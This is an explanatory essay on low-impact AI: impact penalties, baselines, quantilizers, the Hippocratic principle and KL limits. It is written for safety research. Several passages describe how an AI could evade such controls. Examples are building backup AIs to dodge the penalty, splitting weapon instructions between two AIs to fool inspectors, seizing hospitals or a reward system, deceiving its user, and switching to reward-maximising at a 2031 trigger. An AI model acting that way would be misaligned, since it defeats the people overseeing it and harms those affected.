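Coarse-graining does not remove the effects of chaos, because just turning the AI on will eventually change the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on election day. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice over Bob partly because of it, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many small things could have decided such a close election.

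One answer is to count only differences that someone could have predicted beforehand. If Alice has a 50% chance of winning whether the AI is on or off, her victory adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI works out that apricots will make the voter choose Alice, and serves them for that reason, it raises her chance of winning and incurs a penalty.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes how impact penalties can fail without this change. The penalties implemented by then compared the AI's actual course with a single alternative. In a chaotic environment any two courses soon diverge, so nearly every action receives a large penalty. If μ is high, the AI does nothing, and if μ is low enough for it to act, the penalty may no longer prevent serious damage. Arbital adds that once every action incurs the maximum penalty,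 the penalty gives the AI no reason to avoid deliberately steering a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities that average over all disturbances from other sources, but in 2021 they knew of no implementation.

If only predictable differences count, whether an AI is low-impact depends on who is predicting. Arbital asks whether this rule would allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Coarse-graining partly answers this, because an AI that can't predict who will fall ill may still be able to predict that a thousand people will, and a variable that counts sick people would reflect that difference.

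Improvements in the AI's foresight are harder to deal with. Armstrong and Levinstein see limited foresight as useful, since an AI isn't penalised for accidental effects it can't foresee. A better predictor would foresee more consequences of every action, and Lindner and colleagues expect it to have a stronger incentive to do nothing. They don't want to limit the AI's foresight, because it also needs this ability to avoid side effects. Better foresight could therefore change which actions the AI considers low-impact, even if the actions and their consequences stayed the same.

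### When the baseline contains another AI

If the signal fails to arrive, the engineers will probably try again. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they restart the AI within minutes, and that it then does exactly what it would have done the first time. The total variation distance between "on" and "off" is then at most 0.1, even if the AI destroys everything. The test with a threshold ratio of 10 is even weaker, because with just a 10% chance of a restart, no evidence can favour "on" by more than 10 to 1.

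Armstrong and Levinstein raise the problem in a footnote and refer to techniques for making an AI disregard later attempts to start it. The baseline would then be a world in which the AI fails to start and nobody tries again. Ordinary conditional probability handles this baseline badly, because a team that spends years building an AI and gives up after one failed start has probably gone bankrupt or suffered some other misfortune. The AI would have to imitate a world in which that had happened. To avoid this, the definition needs an imagined intervention that stops the second attempt and changes nothing else.

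The engineers might also turn on a different AI. Suppose it has the same kind of penalty, and each AI predicts that the other would ruin the world if it ran instead. Each then calculates that ruining the world would make little difference, because the two ruined worlds look much alike. If each predicted that the other would behave well, each would have a reason to behave well too, but the penalty gives them no reason to prefer this outcome. Delaying the second AI might not help, since both could arrange for the damage to happen on the same later date. If the engineers had a replacement they knew was safe, they could have used it in the first place.

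According to Arbital, Armstrong also noticed that the problem can arise between AIs that run at the same time. If two AIs share a task, and either would do all of it if the other failed, each finds that its own absence would change almost nothing, although together they may have an enormous impact. An AI could create this situation by building its own backup. The backup would add no impact as long as the pair did only what the first AI would have done alone. Each could then treat its own actions as making no difference.

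The small effects of several AIs can also add up, as with the hundred companies whose separate guarantees allowed a large combined risk. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they describe this as a patch for one problem. It is also difficult to apply to robots that can see one another, because a robot that assumes the others are off while watching them work has to find another explanation for what it sees. They say that its behaviour would probably become undefined. A regulator could instead compare the actual world with one in which all the AIs were off. That would show their combined effect, but not which of them should change its behaviour.

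### Options instead of traces

Much of the experimental work on side effects compares what an agent can still do, rather than how the world looks. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) calculate how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from a baseline state, and average the losses. Under this measure, repainting a house could carry a small penalty because the agent can paint it back, although any observer would notice the new colour. Smashing a vase carries a larger penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the intact vase, and the penalty is larger still for smashing a hundred vases.

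Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They give the agent some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task and penalise action a in state s by

Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on goal i after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Increases count as well as decreases, so the agent also pays for gaining power. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make it cautious. But the basic version failed a test in which it should have left its off-switch alone, because it looked only one step ahead and missed most of the effect of disabling the switch.

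These measures concern the agent's own options, which may differ from what matters to people. Naiff and Goel point out that a very powerful agent could transform the world and still be able to achieve all its goals. It could also avoid the penalty for gaining power by building a second agent that it doesn't control. A measure that compares whole worlds would count the second agent's effects. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures require states the agent can observe, which makes them hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments.

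The grid worlds also show why an agent has reason to undo its own effects if the baseline is a world where it never acted. In one, Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

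*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this also removes good reasons to undo something. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The same paper recommends returning to the baseline in which the agent never acted. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory and that researchers need a new one.

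### Newer baselines

No replacement is generally accepted. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends Turner and colleagues' penalty to agents that see only part of their environment. Its reference point is an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is. This is easy to define, but changes that would have happened anyway count towards the agent's impact.

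*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* keeps the world without the AI as its baseline but compares how good the two worlds are for the designer. An AI that breaks a vase leaves things slightly worse than they would have been, which is harmful but not catastrophic. To separate the two, the paper adds an "orthogonal value", which is the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, this could be a landscape of random blocks where a player had built a city. An outcome with value V is catastrophic to degree η if

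V ≤ V_baseline − η × (V_baseline − V_orthogonal)

In the paper's grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An AI that achieved only 3.9 would have destroyed half of the difference, so η would be 0.5. This measure distinguishes breaking a vase from causing a disaster much better than detectability does, but it requires a full account of what the designer values, which low impact was meant to make unnecessary.

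Research on medical decisions suggests that the choice of baseline matters even when everyone agrees on how to score outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a treatment can be better than an alternative on average and still leave many patients worse off. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare three tuberculosis treatments in pairs and find that B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A.

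A simpler case shows how such a circle can arise. Suppose one patient does best on treatment A, second best on B, and worst on C. Another patient's order is B, C, A, and a third's is C, A, B. Switching all three from A to B makes two of them worse off, and so does switching from B to C or from C back to A. Whether a treatment harms most patients therefore depends on which of the others is the baseline. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which rules out circles but requires a measure of value.

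*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) aims to price an agent's side effects under a contract. The contract names the external things that count, such as financial ledgers, production systems and messages to third parties. It also fixes the baseline in advance, as a safe default with which each action is compared, so the operator can't manipulate the price by choosing the default after seeing it. But effects on anything the contract doesn't name cost the operator nothing.

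## How can an AI that must change almost nothing still be useful?

Helping someone changes the world, so any limit on an AI's impact also limits how much good it can do. If the limit is on total variation distance, the most it can help is easy to calculate. Suppose an illness kills 999 of every 1,000 people who catch it, and an AI is looking for a cure. A patient can play the guessing game by answering "on" if she recovers and "off" if she doesn't. Her advantage is the amount by which the AI raises her chance of recovery, and no distinguisher's advantage can exceed the total variation distance. With a permitted distance of 0.01, her chance can therefore rise from 0.1% to at most 1.1%.

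The same limit applies to benefits that come in degrees, such as extra years of life. If the benefit B always lies between a worst and a best value, then

E[B with the AI on] − E[B with the AI off] ≤ TV × (best − worst)

To see why, take any threshold between the worst and best values of B. The probability that B exceeds it differs between the worlds by at most TV. The average of this probability over all thresholds is the expected benefit's position on the scale from worst to best, as a fraction, so that position can't differ by more than TV either. If a treatment could add anything from 0 to 40 years to a patient's life, an AI with a TV of 0.01 could add at most 0.4 years on average, or about five months.

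Considering only distinguishers with realistic computing power doesn't solve this problem, because a patient can easily notice that she has recovered. Applying the definition to one patient at a time does help, since an AI that treats a million people could then save 10,000 more of them and still pass. But it could also pass if it killed an extra 10,000, even though national statistics would reveal either effect.

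### Why useful data can always hurt someone

Privacy researchers found a similar conflict. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proves that no useful database can guarantee this. In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The tip reveals little by itself, but together with the database it gives her exact height, even if the database doesn't include her.

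The general proof constructs such a tip for any useful database. People can learn something from a useful database that they couldn't have predicted, such as whether more men or women caught flu last winter. Suppose both were equally likely. Someone who knows the data and whether a certain man has a disease can then say, for example, "He has it if more women than men caught flu, and otherwise he doesn't." Anyone with the database can use this tip to work out whether he is ill, but without the database the tip is no more help than a coin toss. For longer secrets, Dwork turns the database's answers into a string of nearly random bits and uses it as an encryption key. The construction still works if the database adds noise, as long as its answers stay close enough to the truth.

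Encryption avoids the problem because only the intended reader has the key, so the message can be useless to an eavesdropper. But anyone who can learn from a public database can also misuse it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself." They concede that their attacker is arguably contrived, and they don't think privacy research should stop. Dwork's answer was differential privacy, which limits only the effect of a person's own record.

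An AI's useful output can also cause harm by combining with something already in the world. A correct answer about chemistry may give a poisoner the one fact they lacked. Whether it does depends on what the poisoner already knows, so no property of an informative answer can rule this out by itself. Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to allow a particular benefit while still penalising other changes, rather than trying to make every useful output safe.

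### Lowering the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein's AI maximises u − μR, where u is its task score, R is a penalty for impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. They consider it unsafe to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and then lower μ until it acts, because nobody knows the right value or how fast to approach it. A million small reductions might leave the AI idle, and the next might make it skip all the safe plans and choose a dangerous one.

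A safe setting may not exist. Suppose an AI for treating cancer has three plans, and R is total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1.

| Plan | u | R | u − μR at μ = 1 | u − μR at μ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer patients a new drug | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Seize every hospital and laboratory | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

As μ varies, the AI switches directly from doing nothing to seizing the hospitals, and no value of μ makes it choose the drug. Because people would notice an effective drug, developing it already incurs 90% of the largest possible penalty, and seizing the hospitals adds little to that. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this sort of case as the method's central failure. Even the news that an AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI.

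Engineers who train neural networks have similar trouble with penalties. *Position* (2025), which recommends replacing penalties with explicit constraints, notes that the effects of changing a penalty's weight are often hard to predict, and that a weight suited to one problem rarely suits another. In its example, the goal is for a network to keep half its parameters. The first two weights tried kept too few and too many, and it took five more steps to find the right one. This kind of search works only if it is possible to overshoot and go back, which it may not be once an AI has seized the hospitals.

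*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. An agent with an imperfect goal is penalised for moving away from plans that someone could have chosen while knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Under a mild condition, some combination of imperfect goal and penalty strength gives better results than those plans. The theorem shows only that such a combination exists, so a designer would still have to find it.

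Even a penalty that reduces harm may discourage useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another, including "trap" favours that can damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours lowered the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by seven percentage points. This penalty targeted one known kind of harm, which is much easier than penalising impact in general.

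### A message that doesn't count

Armstrong and Levinstein's next option is to exempt the AI's output. Suppose the AI sends one message, O. The engineers add a backup system that sends a random message if the AI is off, so that every message is possible in both worlds. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the message was the same:

R = max over V of | P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O) |

Here X means that the AI is on, and V is a list of values for the variables that describe the world. If the AI sends the recipe for a cancer drug, we compare the resulting world with one in which the random system happened to send the same recipe. Patients recover in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalized for their recovery. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, it is penalized, because a random message that happened to contain the recipe wouldn't have done that.

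The comparison needs care because the message is so unlikely to arise by chance. A random generator would produce a particular 1,000-letter recipe with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹⁵, so anyone who saw it produce a working recipe would reasonably conclude that somebody had tampered with it. To exclude tampering from the baseline, the definition again requires an imagined intervention that sets the message to O and changes nothing else.

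Even with that correction, the message can do any amount of harm. It could contain a recipe for a poison, or a letter that persuades its reader to connect the AI to the internet. Whatever the reader does next follows from O, so it happens in the baseline too. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the exemption doesn't make the message safe. It does confine the danger to the message, which is valuable if somebody can check it thoroughly. Like a permitted flow in a noninterference rule, the exemption restricts the route of an influence but not its content.

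### Conditioning on success

The message would be less suspicious if something else could plausibly have written it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting a human, a chatbot or some other source of sensible messages in the box as the backup. But if the message counts towards impact, the AI has a reason to imitate the backup perfectly and do nothing more. They therefore exempt a result, instead of the message, from the impact measure.

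Suppose there are 1,000 stocks. The AI recommends one if it is on, and a random selector does if it is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the recommended stock outperformed all the others. Call the announcement of success A. The penalty compares the world where A happens with the AI on to the world where A happens with the AI off. With the AI off, A has a probability of one in 1,000, which is unusual but not bizarre. The AI may raise that probability as far as it can, provided that a world in which it succeeds resembles one in which the random selector got lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

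This approach avoids the limit on benefits. If the AI always picks the winner, the total variation distance between "on" and "off" is at least 0.999, yet the penalty can be zero. The approach also avoids having to define success in full. Telling an AI to make the announcement, A, happen would be dangerous, because the AI could bribe or threaten the people who make it. With the AI off, nobody has that incentive, so A is a reasonable sign of real success, and the AI has to keep its own successes similar to those.

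However, the pump also raises the probability of whatever tends to accompany success. Armstrong and Levinstein first describe the scheme with an AI that should multiply its owners' fortune by ten. Suppose this has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening without the AI, and one in five such fortunes comes from fraud. An AI that made the fortune certain, and matched the baseline perfectly, would raise the chance of a fraudulent fortune from one in 5,000 to one in five. The stock version is safer in this respect because a random selector's luck is unrelated to why the winning company did well.

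Both versions ignore worlds in which nobody makes the announcement. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of killing everyone within the year. Nobody would be left to make the announcement in those cases, so the penalty would apply only to the other 10%, where everything may be normal. A designer could fix this with a second penalty for worlds without the announcement, but the example shows that an exemption can easily cover more than the designer intended.

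### Two AIs and an asteroid

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a correctly aimed laser can deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to give the coordinates, because saving the Earth is an enormous change. Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to give the correct x-coordinate while having a low impact, but her goal counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody gives the correct y-coordinate and the laser misses, so her answer changes almost nothing and she gives it. Bob gives the y-coordinate because his goal counts only worlds in which Alice is off. Since both are almost certainly on, the laser hits.

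In theory, this allows one huge benefit while still forbidding Alice to escape or take over the world, since either would have a large impact even with Bob off. It works only if nobody else could supply the missing coordinate. If astronomers had a 10% chance of working out y themselves, Alice's answer would give the Earth a 10% chance of being saved, which is no longer a low impact. Alice also plans for a world that the asteroid is about to hit, so she is penalised little for harm that would appear only afterwards. One reader of the original proposal imagined an AI in her position running a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, and choosing investors who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid hit.

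The coordinate could be dangerous too. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017) that if the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" coordinate might affect the world through some mechanism nobody intended. She argued that if people already have an exact mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could instead use a system that only solves mathematical problems.

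Armstrong himself identified a more basic flaw. Instead of giving the coordinate directly, Alice could build a robot that gives it if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only worlds where Bob is off, and the robot is harmless in those worlds. The robot could therefore be dangerous whenever Bob is on without adding to her penalty, even if he has a 99.9999% chance of being on. Alice has no particular reason to build a dangerous robot, but the penalty wouldn't deter her from building one.

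A natural repair is to forbid plans that treat the two cases differently. Armstrong considered requiring that a superintelligent observer who did not know Alice's assumption be unable to work out from her output that it mattered whether Bob was on or off. This is another indistinguishability test, and it requires a way to recognise artificial rules such as "if Bob is off, do nothing, and if Bob is on, start a nuclear war". Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green before a certain date and blue after it. The word seems artificial, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to tell natural concepts from artificial ones.

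In the forum post *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories and reduced impact*, Armstrong tries to define natural concepts by how strongly they depend on the other AI. He allows the probability of each relevant event to change by a factor of at most 100 when the other AI is switched on. Aiming the laser correctly is permitted because it makes a collision only about ten times less likely. A commenter rightly objects that a hundredfold increase is far too much for nuclear war, since it would turn a 0.5% risk into a 50% risk. Armstrong replies that he would reduce the factor to 2 and exempt an announcement, a week later, that the asteroid had missed. The repair therefore also needs the previous exemption, and he says he isn't sure the idea is sound.

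Another reader extended the two-AI scheme to yes/no questions. Suppose people want to know whether a drug is safe. They also choose an unimportant mathematical question that AIs can answer and people can't, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. One AI says whether the two questions have the same answer, and the other answers the mathematical question. Each reply alone is as uninformative as a coin toss, but together they reveal whether the drug is safe. Dwork's proof splits a secret in the same way, between the tip and the database. Two AIs could also split the instructions for a weapon this way, and an inspector who examined only one half would see random symbols. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a related result about abilities, that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone.

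### Exempting the consequences of the task

An AI can cause harm through anything its designer exempts, whether that is a message, the events that accompany success or the worlds in which Bob is on. The broadest exemption would cover everything that follows from completing the task. Arbital objects that an AI told to paint cars pink could use paint made of tiny self-replicating machines, and their spread across the planet would be exempt because it follows from the painted cars.

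Arbital considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing a task would have, as a way to separate wanted consequences from unwanted ones without relying on people's values. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads its owner to notice, and very few involve self-replicating machines. However, nobody has defined "most ways" precisely, and typical consequences aren't always the ones people want. For example, the operators of a nuclear power station would want an AI shutting it down to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown released more.

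Arbital suggests that a short list of permitted consequences might be enough for a limited task. If the task is to cure cancer, the list could include people feeling healthier, living longer and using more resources, and the AI would minimise its other effects. Alternatively, the AI could report all the large effects it expects, in order of size, and let its operators decide which to allow. An impact measure would then only have to find the large effects, but the operators would have to understand each effect well enough to tell whether it was harmful.

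## What is guaranteed if an AI must act almost like a trusted person?

Comparing whole futures requires someone to predict them. One alternative is to compare only actions, by asking whether the AI does roughly what a trusted person would have done after seeing the same things. The baseline is then a world in which that person does the job, rather than one in which the AI is off.

Requiring an AI to act almost like a trusted person works surprisingly well even when small choices have unpredictable effects. In Armstrong and Levinstein's breakfast example, an AI serves apricots to a fickle voter, and Alice wins the election. Suppose a trusted cook would have served apricots half the time in the same circumstances, and the AI does too. Alice then has the same chance of winning as she would have had with the cook, and nobody needs to forecast the election to know this. If the AI serves apricots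 because it has worked out that they will sway the vote, its choices at breakfast already differ from the cook's.

To see why this works, write h for everything that has happened before a given step, a for the next action and o for what the world does in response. The probability of a complete history is a product over all the steps:

P(history) = Π π(a | h) × μ(o | h, a)

Here π describes whoever is acting and μ describes the world. If we divide the history's probability with the AI by its probability with the cook, every μ cancels, leaving only the ratios of the AI's action probabilities to the cook's. If the product of those ratios never exceeds 100, no event can be more than 100 times as likely with the AI as with the cook, however long or complicated the chain of causes leading to it.

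This is the post-processing rule applied to actions, so it again requires that the AI have no other influence on the world. The world's response must also depend on the action and not on who takes it. That condition fails if the voter refuses food from a machine.

### Quantilizers

An AI that copied a trusted person exactly would perform no better than that person. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a compromise by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Her "quantilizer" starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by their expected score on the task and samples from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it acts as the person would in the 1% of cases with the highest expected scores.

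Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the mathematics. If the trusted person chooses action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

with a small adjustment for an action that straddles the cut-off. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

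E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted person's. The proof assumes only that harm is never negative, so the bound covers harms that nobody thought to list. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster with a single choice, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. If the person has no chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer has none either.

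Carey also proves that, among strategies with this guarantee, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score. A strategy that raises the probability of any action by more than a factor of 1/q breaks the guarantee when all the harm comes from that action. Penalising unusual actions does not secure the guarantee, because an agent that maximises its score minus such a penalty tends to settle on one action, as the forum post *When to use quantilization* points out. If the person would have chosen that action one time in 10,000, the agent has made it 10,000 times as likely.

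The quantilizer's limit is a one-sided form of differential privacy with δ = 0 and ε = ln(1/q), which is about 4.6 for q = 0.01. Differential privacy would also limit how far probabilities can fall, but a quantilizer never takes actions below its cut-off. Its total variation distance from the person is 1 − q, or 0.99, so an observer who knew the scores could nearly always tell the two apart. A quantilizer can be useful because this distance is so large. If a medical team has a 1% chance of finding a cure, a quantilizer imitating the team could in principle find it every time, whereas an AI held to a total variation distance of 0.01 would have at most a 2% chance.

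Because the guarantee is one-sided, good habits can disappear along with the low-scoring actions. Suppose a surgeon forgets to count her instruments after 1% of operations, and counting doesn't affect the score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make forgetting up to 100 times as likely, so it might never count them. Carey shows that the guarantee on overall performance requires an upper limit on the benefits that the score leaves out. If the unscored effects could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* says this applies to fully autonomous, general-purpose AI, since its actions could have enormous good or bad effects. Quantilizing is more plausible for limited tasks that a person already does fairly well.

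Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores differed from what the designer wanted. Programs trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned, so it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations outperformed these programs on every task. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

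### Ten choices in a row

MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because small differences compound over repeated choices, as they do under differential privacy. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the highest-scoring option at each step is a risky variant that the trusted person has a one-in-four chance of choosing. Disaster follows only if she chooses it all ten times, which has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

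| How the AI chooses | Highest probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly as the person does | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the top 1% of complete plans | 1 in 10,000 |
| From the top 1% of actions at each step | Certain |
| From the top 63% of actions at each step | 1 in 10,000 |

An AI that quantilizes each step separately picks the risky variant every time, even though no single step is unusual for a person. Over ten such steps, the bound on its risk is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times the person's risk. To keep the whole plan's bound at 100 times the person's risk, the AI can allow each step a factor of only about 1.6, which is why the cut-off in the last row is so lenient. With 1,000 steps, the AI would have to sample from the top 99.5% each time and would hardly improve on the person.

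Risk increases much less if harm doesn't depend on combinations of steps. If each of the ten steps separately had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster when the person acted, the person's total risk would be one in 100,000. Quantilizing each step would raise the total to at most one in 1,000, so the factor is still 100.

Quantilizing complete plans avoids the compounding, but a complete plan needs a response to every situation, and nobody can write down all of a person's responses. An AI with a good model of the person and the world could instead simulate 100 complete attempts and carry out the best one. A disastrous plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so this method also multiplies its probability by at most 100. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a more exact method for worlds with a limited number of states and known rules for moving between them. It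 assumes that the unknown harm takes the form of a penalty added to the reward, and it finds the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the ten-step example, the state would have to record how many risky variants the AI had already chosen.

### The Hippocratic principle

A bound of 1/q times the person's risk still allows an AI to do more harm than she would. Kosoy has proposed a stricter requirement, the Hippocratic principle, which says that an AI shouldn't make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if she had handled them herself. A user who has such an AI is at least as well off running it as thinking about other designs, since she could have done that thinking without it.

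In the formal version, the AI is unsure which of many possible universes it is in, including what the user is like. For each universe it compares the value of the outcome under her policy with the value under its own. It then averages only the shortfalls:

average over universes of max(0, value with the user − value with the AI) ≤ a small tolerance

This must hold whichever event people choose as the point to end the experiment and measure the result. Because the formula ignores gains, a larger gain in one universe can't offset a large loss in another.

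To show that an AI could satisfy the principle and still be useful, Kosoy sketches a method called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user and the AI share a keyboard, and at any moment the AI either types or lets the user type. She regularly reports a timeline of her chances of succeeding or failing by various dates if she carries on alone. The AI watches her to learn what she tends to do and how her reports change afterwards.

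An AI that maximised the user's reported chance of success could deceive her or hack the reporting system. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure and limits it by quantilizing, which means the AI samples from the best-scoring fraction φ of what the user might do. If the probability of harm under the user's own policy is ε, the probability of harm under the AI's policy is at most ε/φ.

Suppose she reports a 40% chance of eventual success and a 1% chance of failing within the next hour. The AI plans that hour by sampling from the best fifth of the actions she might take, ranked by the timeline she would report at the end. The risk of failure or corruption during the hour is then at most 1%/0.2, or 5%. If the AI expects her to report a 60% chance of success on average, false reports can account for at most five of those percentage points, so her true chance is at least 55%. That is higher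 than 40%, so the AI should take the keyboard. If it expected an average report of only 43%, the guaranteed chance would be 38%, and it should let her type.

The interval has to be short, such as an hour, because the bound is useless for the whole task. With a 60% chance of eventual failure, ε/φ would be 3, which limits nothing. But a user who expects to fail eventually may be confident that she won't fail today. After each successful hour she is probably still uncorrupted, so the AI can rely on her new timeline and repeat the process.

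One reader objected that a clever AI could string together hours of human-looking behaviour to reach a goal no human wanted, as in the ten-step plan. Kosoy replied that the AI has no distant goal, because it chooses each hour's actions only for the report at the end of that hour. This answers the objection if the reports are good, which requires the user to judge her short-term risks accurately and to evaluate positions she would have reached only by luck. Kosoy expects such an AI to play chess much better than its user but worse than an unrestricted program, since it would miss strong moves whose merits the user can't see.

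### Two other ways to measure closeness

The quantilizer's limit applies to the largest ratio between the AI's probabilities and the person's. Total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence are the obvious alternatives. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine both for an agent that maximises an imperfect reward. (Their first author is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who wrote about copyright.)

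A limit on total variation distance provably fails even if the AI has a perfect copy of the trusted person to compare itself with. The only actions that become more likely under such a limit are those with the highest possible expected reward. If the permitted distance is 0.01, the best strategy is to move 1% of the probability from the person's lowest-scoring behaviour to the plan that maximises reward. If that plan is to seize control of the reward system, the AI has a 1% chance of doing so, even if the person never would.

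The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the AI's policy from the person's is the average, over the AI's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the AI's probability of taking an action to the person's. It is infinite if the AI ever does something the person never would, so a finite limit on it rules out such actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this measure for that reason, and describe limiting it as the standard way to restrain leading language models during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs.

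However, limiting an average logarithm constrains rare events much less than limiting the largest ratio does. The probabilities below are new worst-case calculations for a harm that the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing. Divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Limit over the whole task | Highest probability of the harm | If the person would never cause it |
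|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Divergence of 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0 |
| Divergence of 10 nats | 76% | 0 |
| Ratio of 100 (quantilizer with q = 0.01) | 0.01% | 0 |

An AI can keep its divergence from the person small by behaving exactly like them most of the time and confining its unusual behaviour to a few cases. A quantilizer with ln(1/q) = 10, which allows probability ratios of up to about 22,000, would raise the same risk to at most 2.2%, instead of 76%.

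### When the trusted person is a model

In practice, developers don't have a perfect description of a person, so they use a predictive model trained on what people have done. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting how far an AI diverges from such a model can guarantee almost nothing about how far it diverges from the people themselves.

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but a model trained on her behavior gives it a 1% chance. The model is still a good one, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An AI that matches the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but it presses the button 1% of the time, so its divergence from the person is infinite. Training pushes a model to give high probability to what people do, but pushes it much more weakly to rule out what they don't do.

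The main theorem is about an idealised learner that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones.

1. Take any explanation of how the person behaves. Now add a rule such as "from the first moment the year is 2031, do whatever maximises reward."
2. Both versions fit all the data equally well until 2031, because the triggering event has never happened.
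3. If the extra rule takes 20 bits to write down, the learner gives the second version about a millionth of the weight of the first. It can't give it less without being overconfident about a situation it has never seen.
4. When 2031 arrives, the AI starts maximising reward. This costs it about 14 nats of divergence, the logarithm of a million.
5. The learner sees the AI's actions and concludes that the second version was right. It now predicts reward-maximising behaviour, so the AI can continue at almost no further cost.

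The 20 bits are an illustration, but the theorem shows that the number of bits needed depends only on how simple the reward, the event and one further quantity in the calculation are. It doesn't depend on how safe the people were, or directly on how much data the learner has. More data makes simple new events scarcer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

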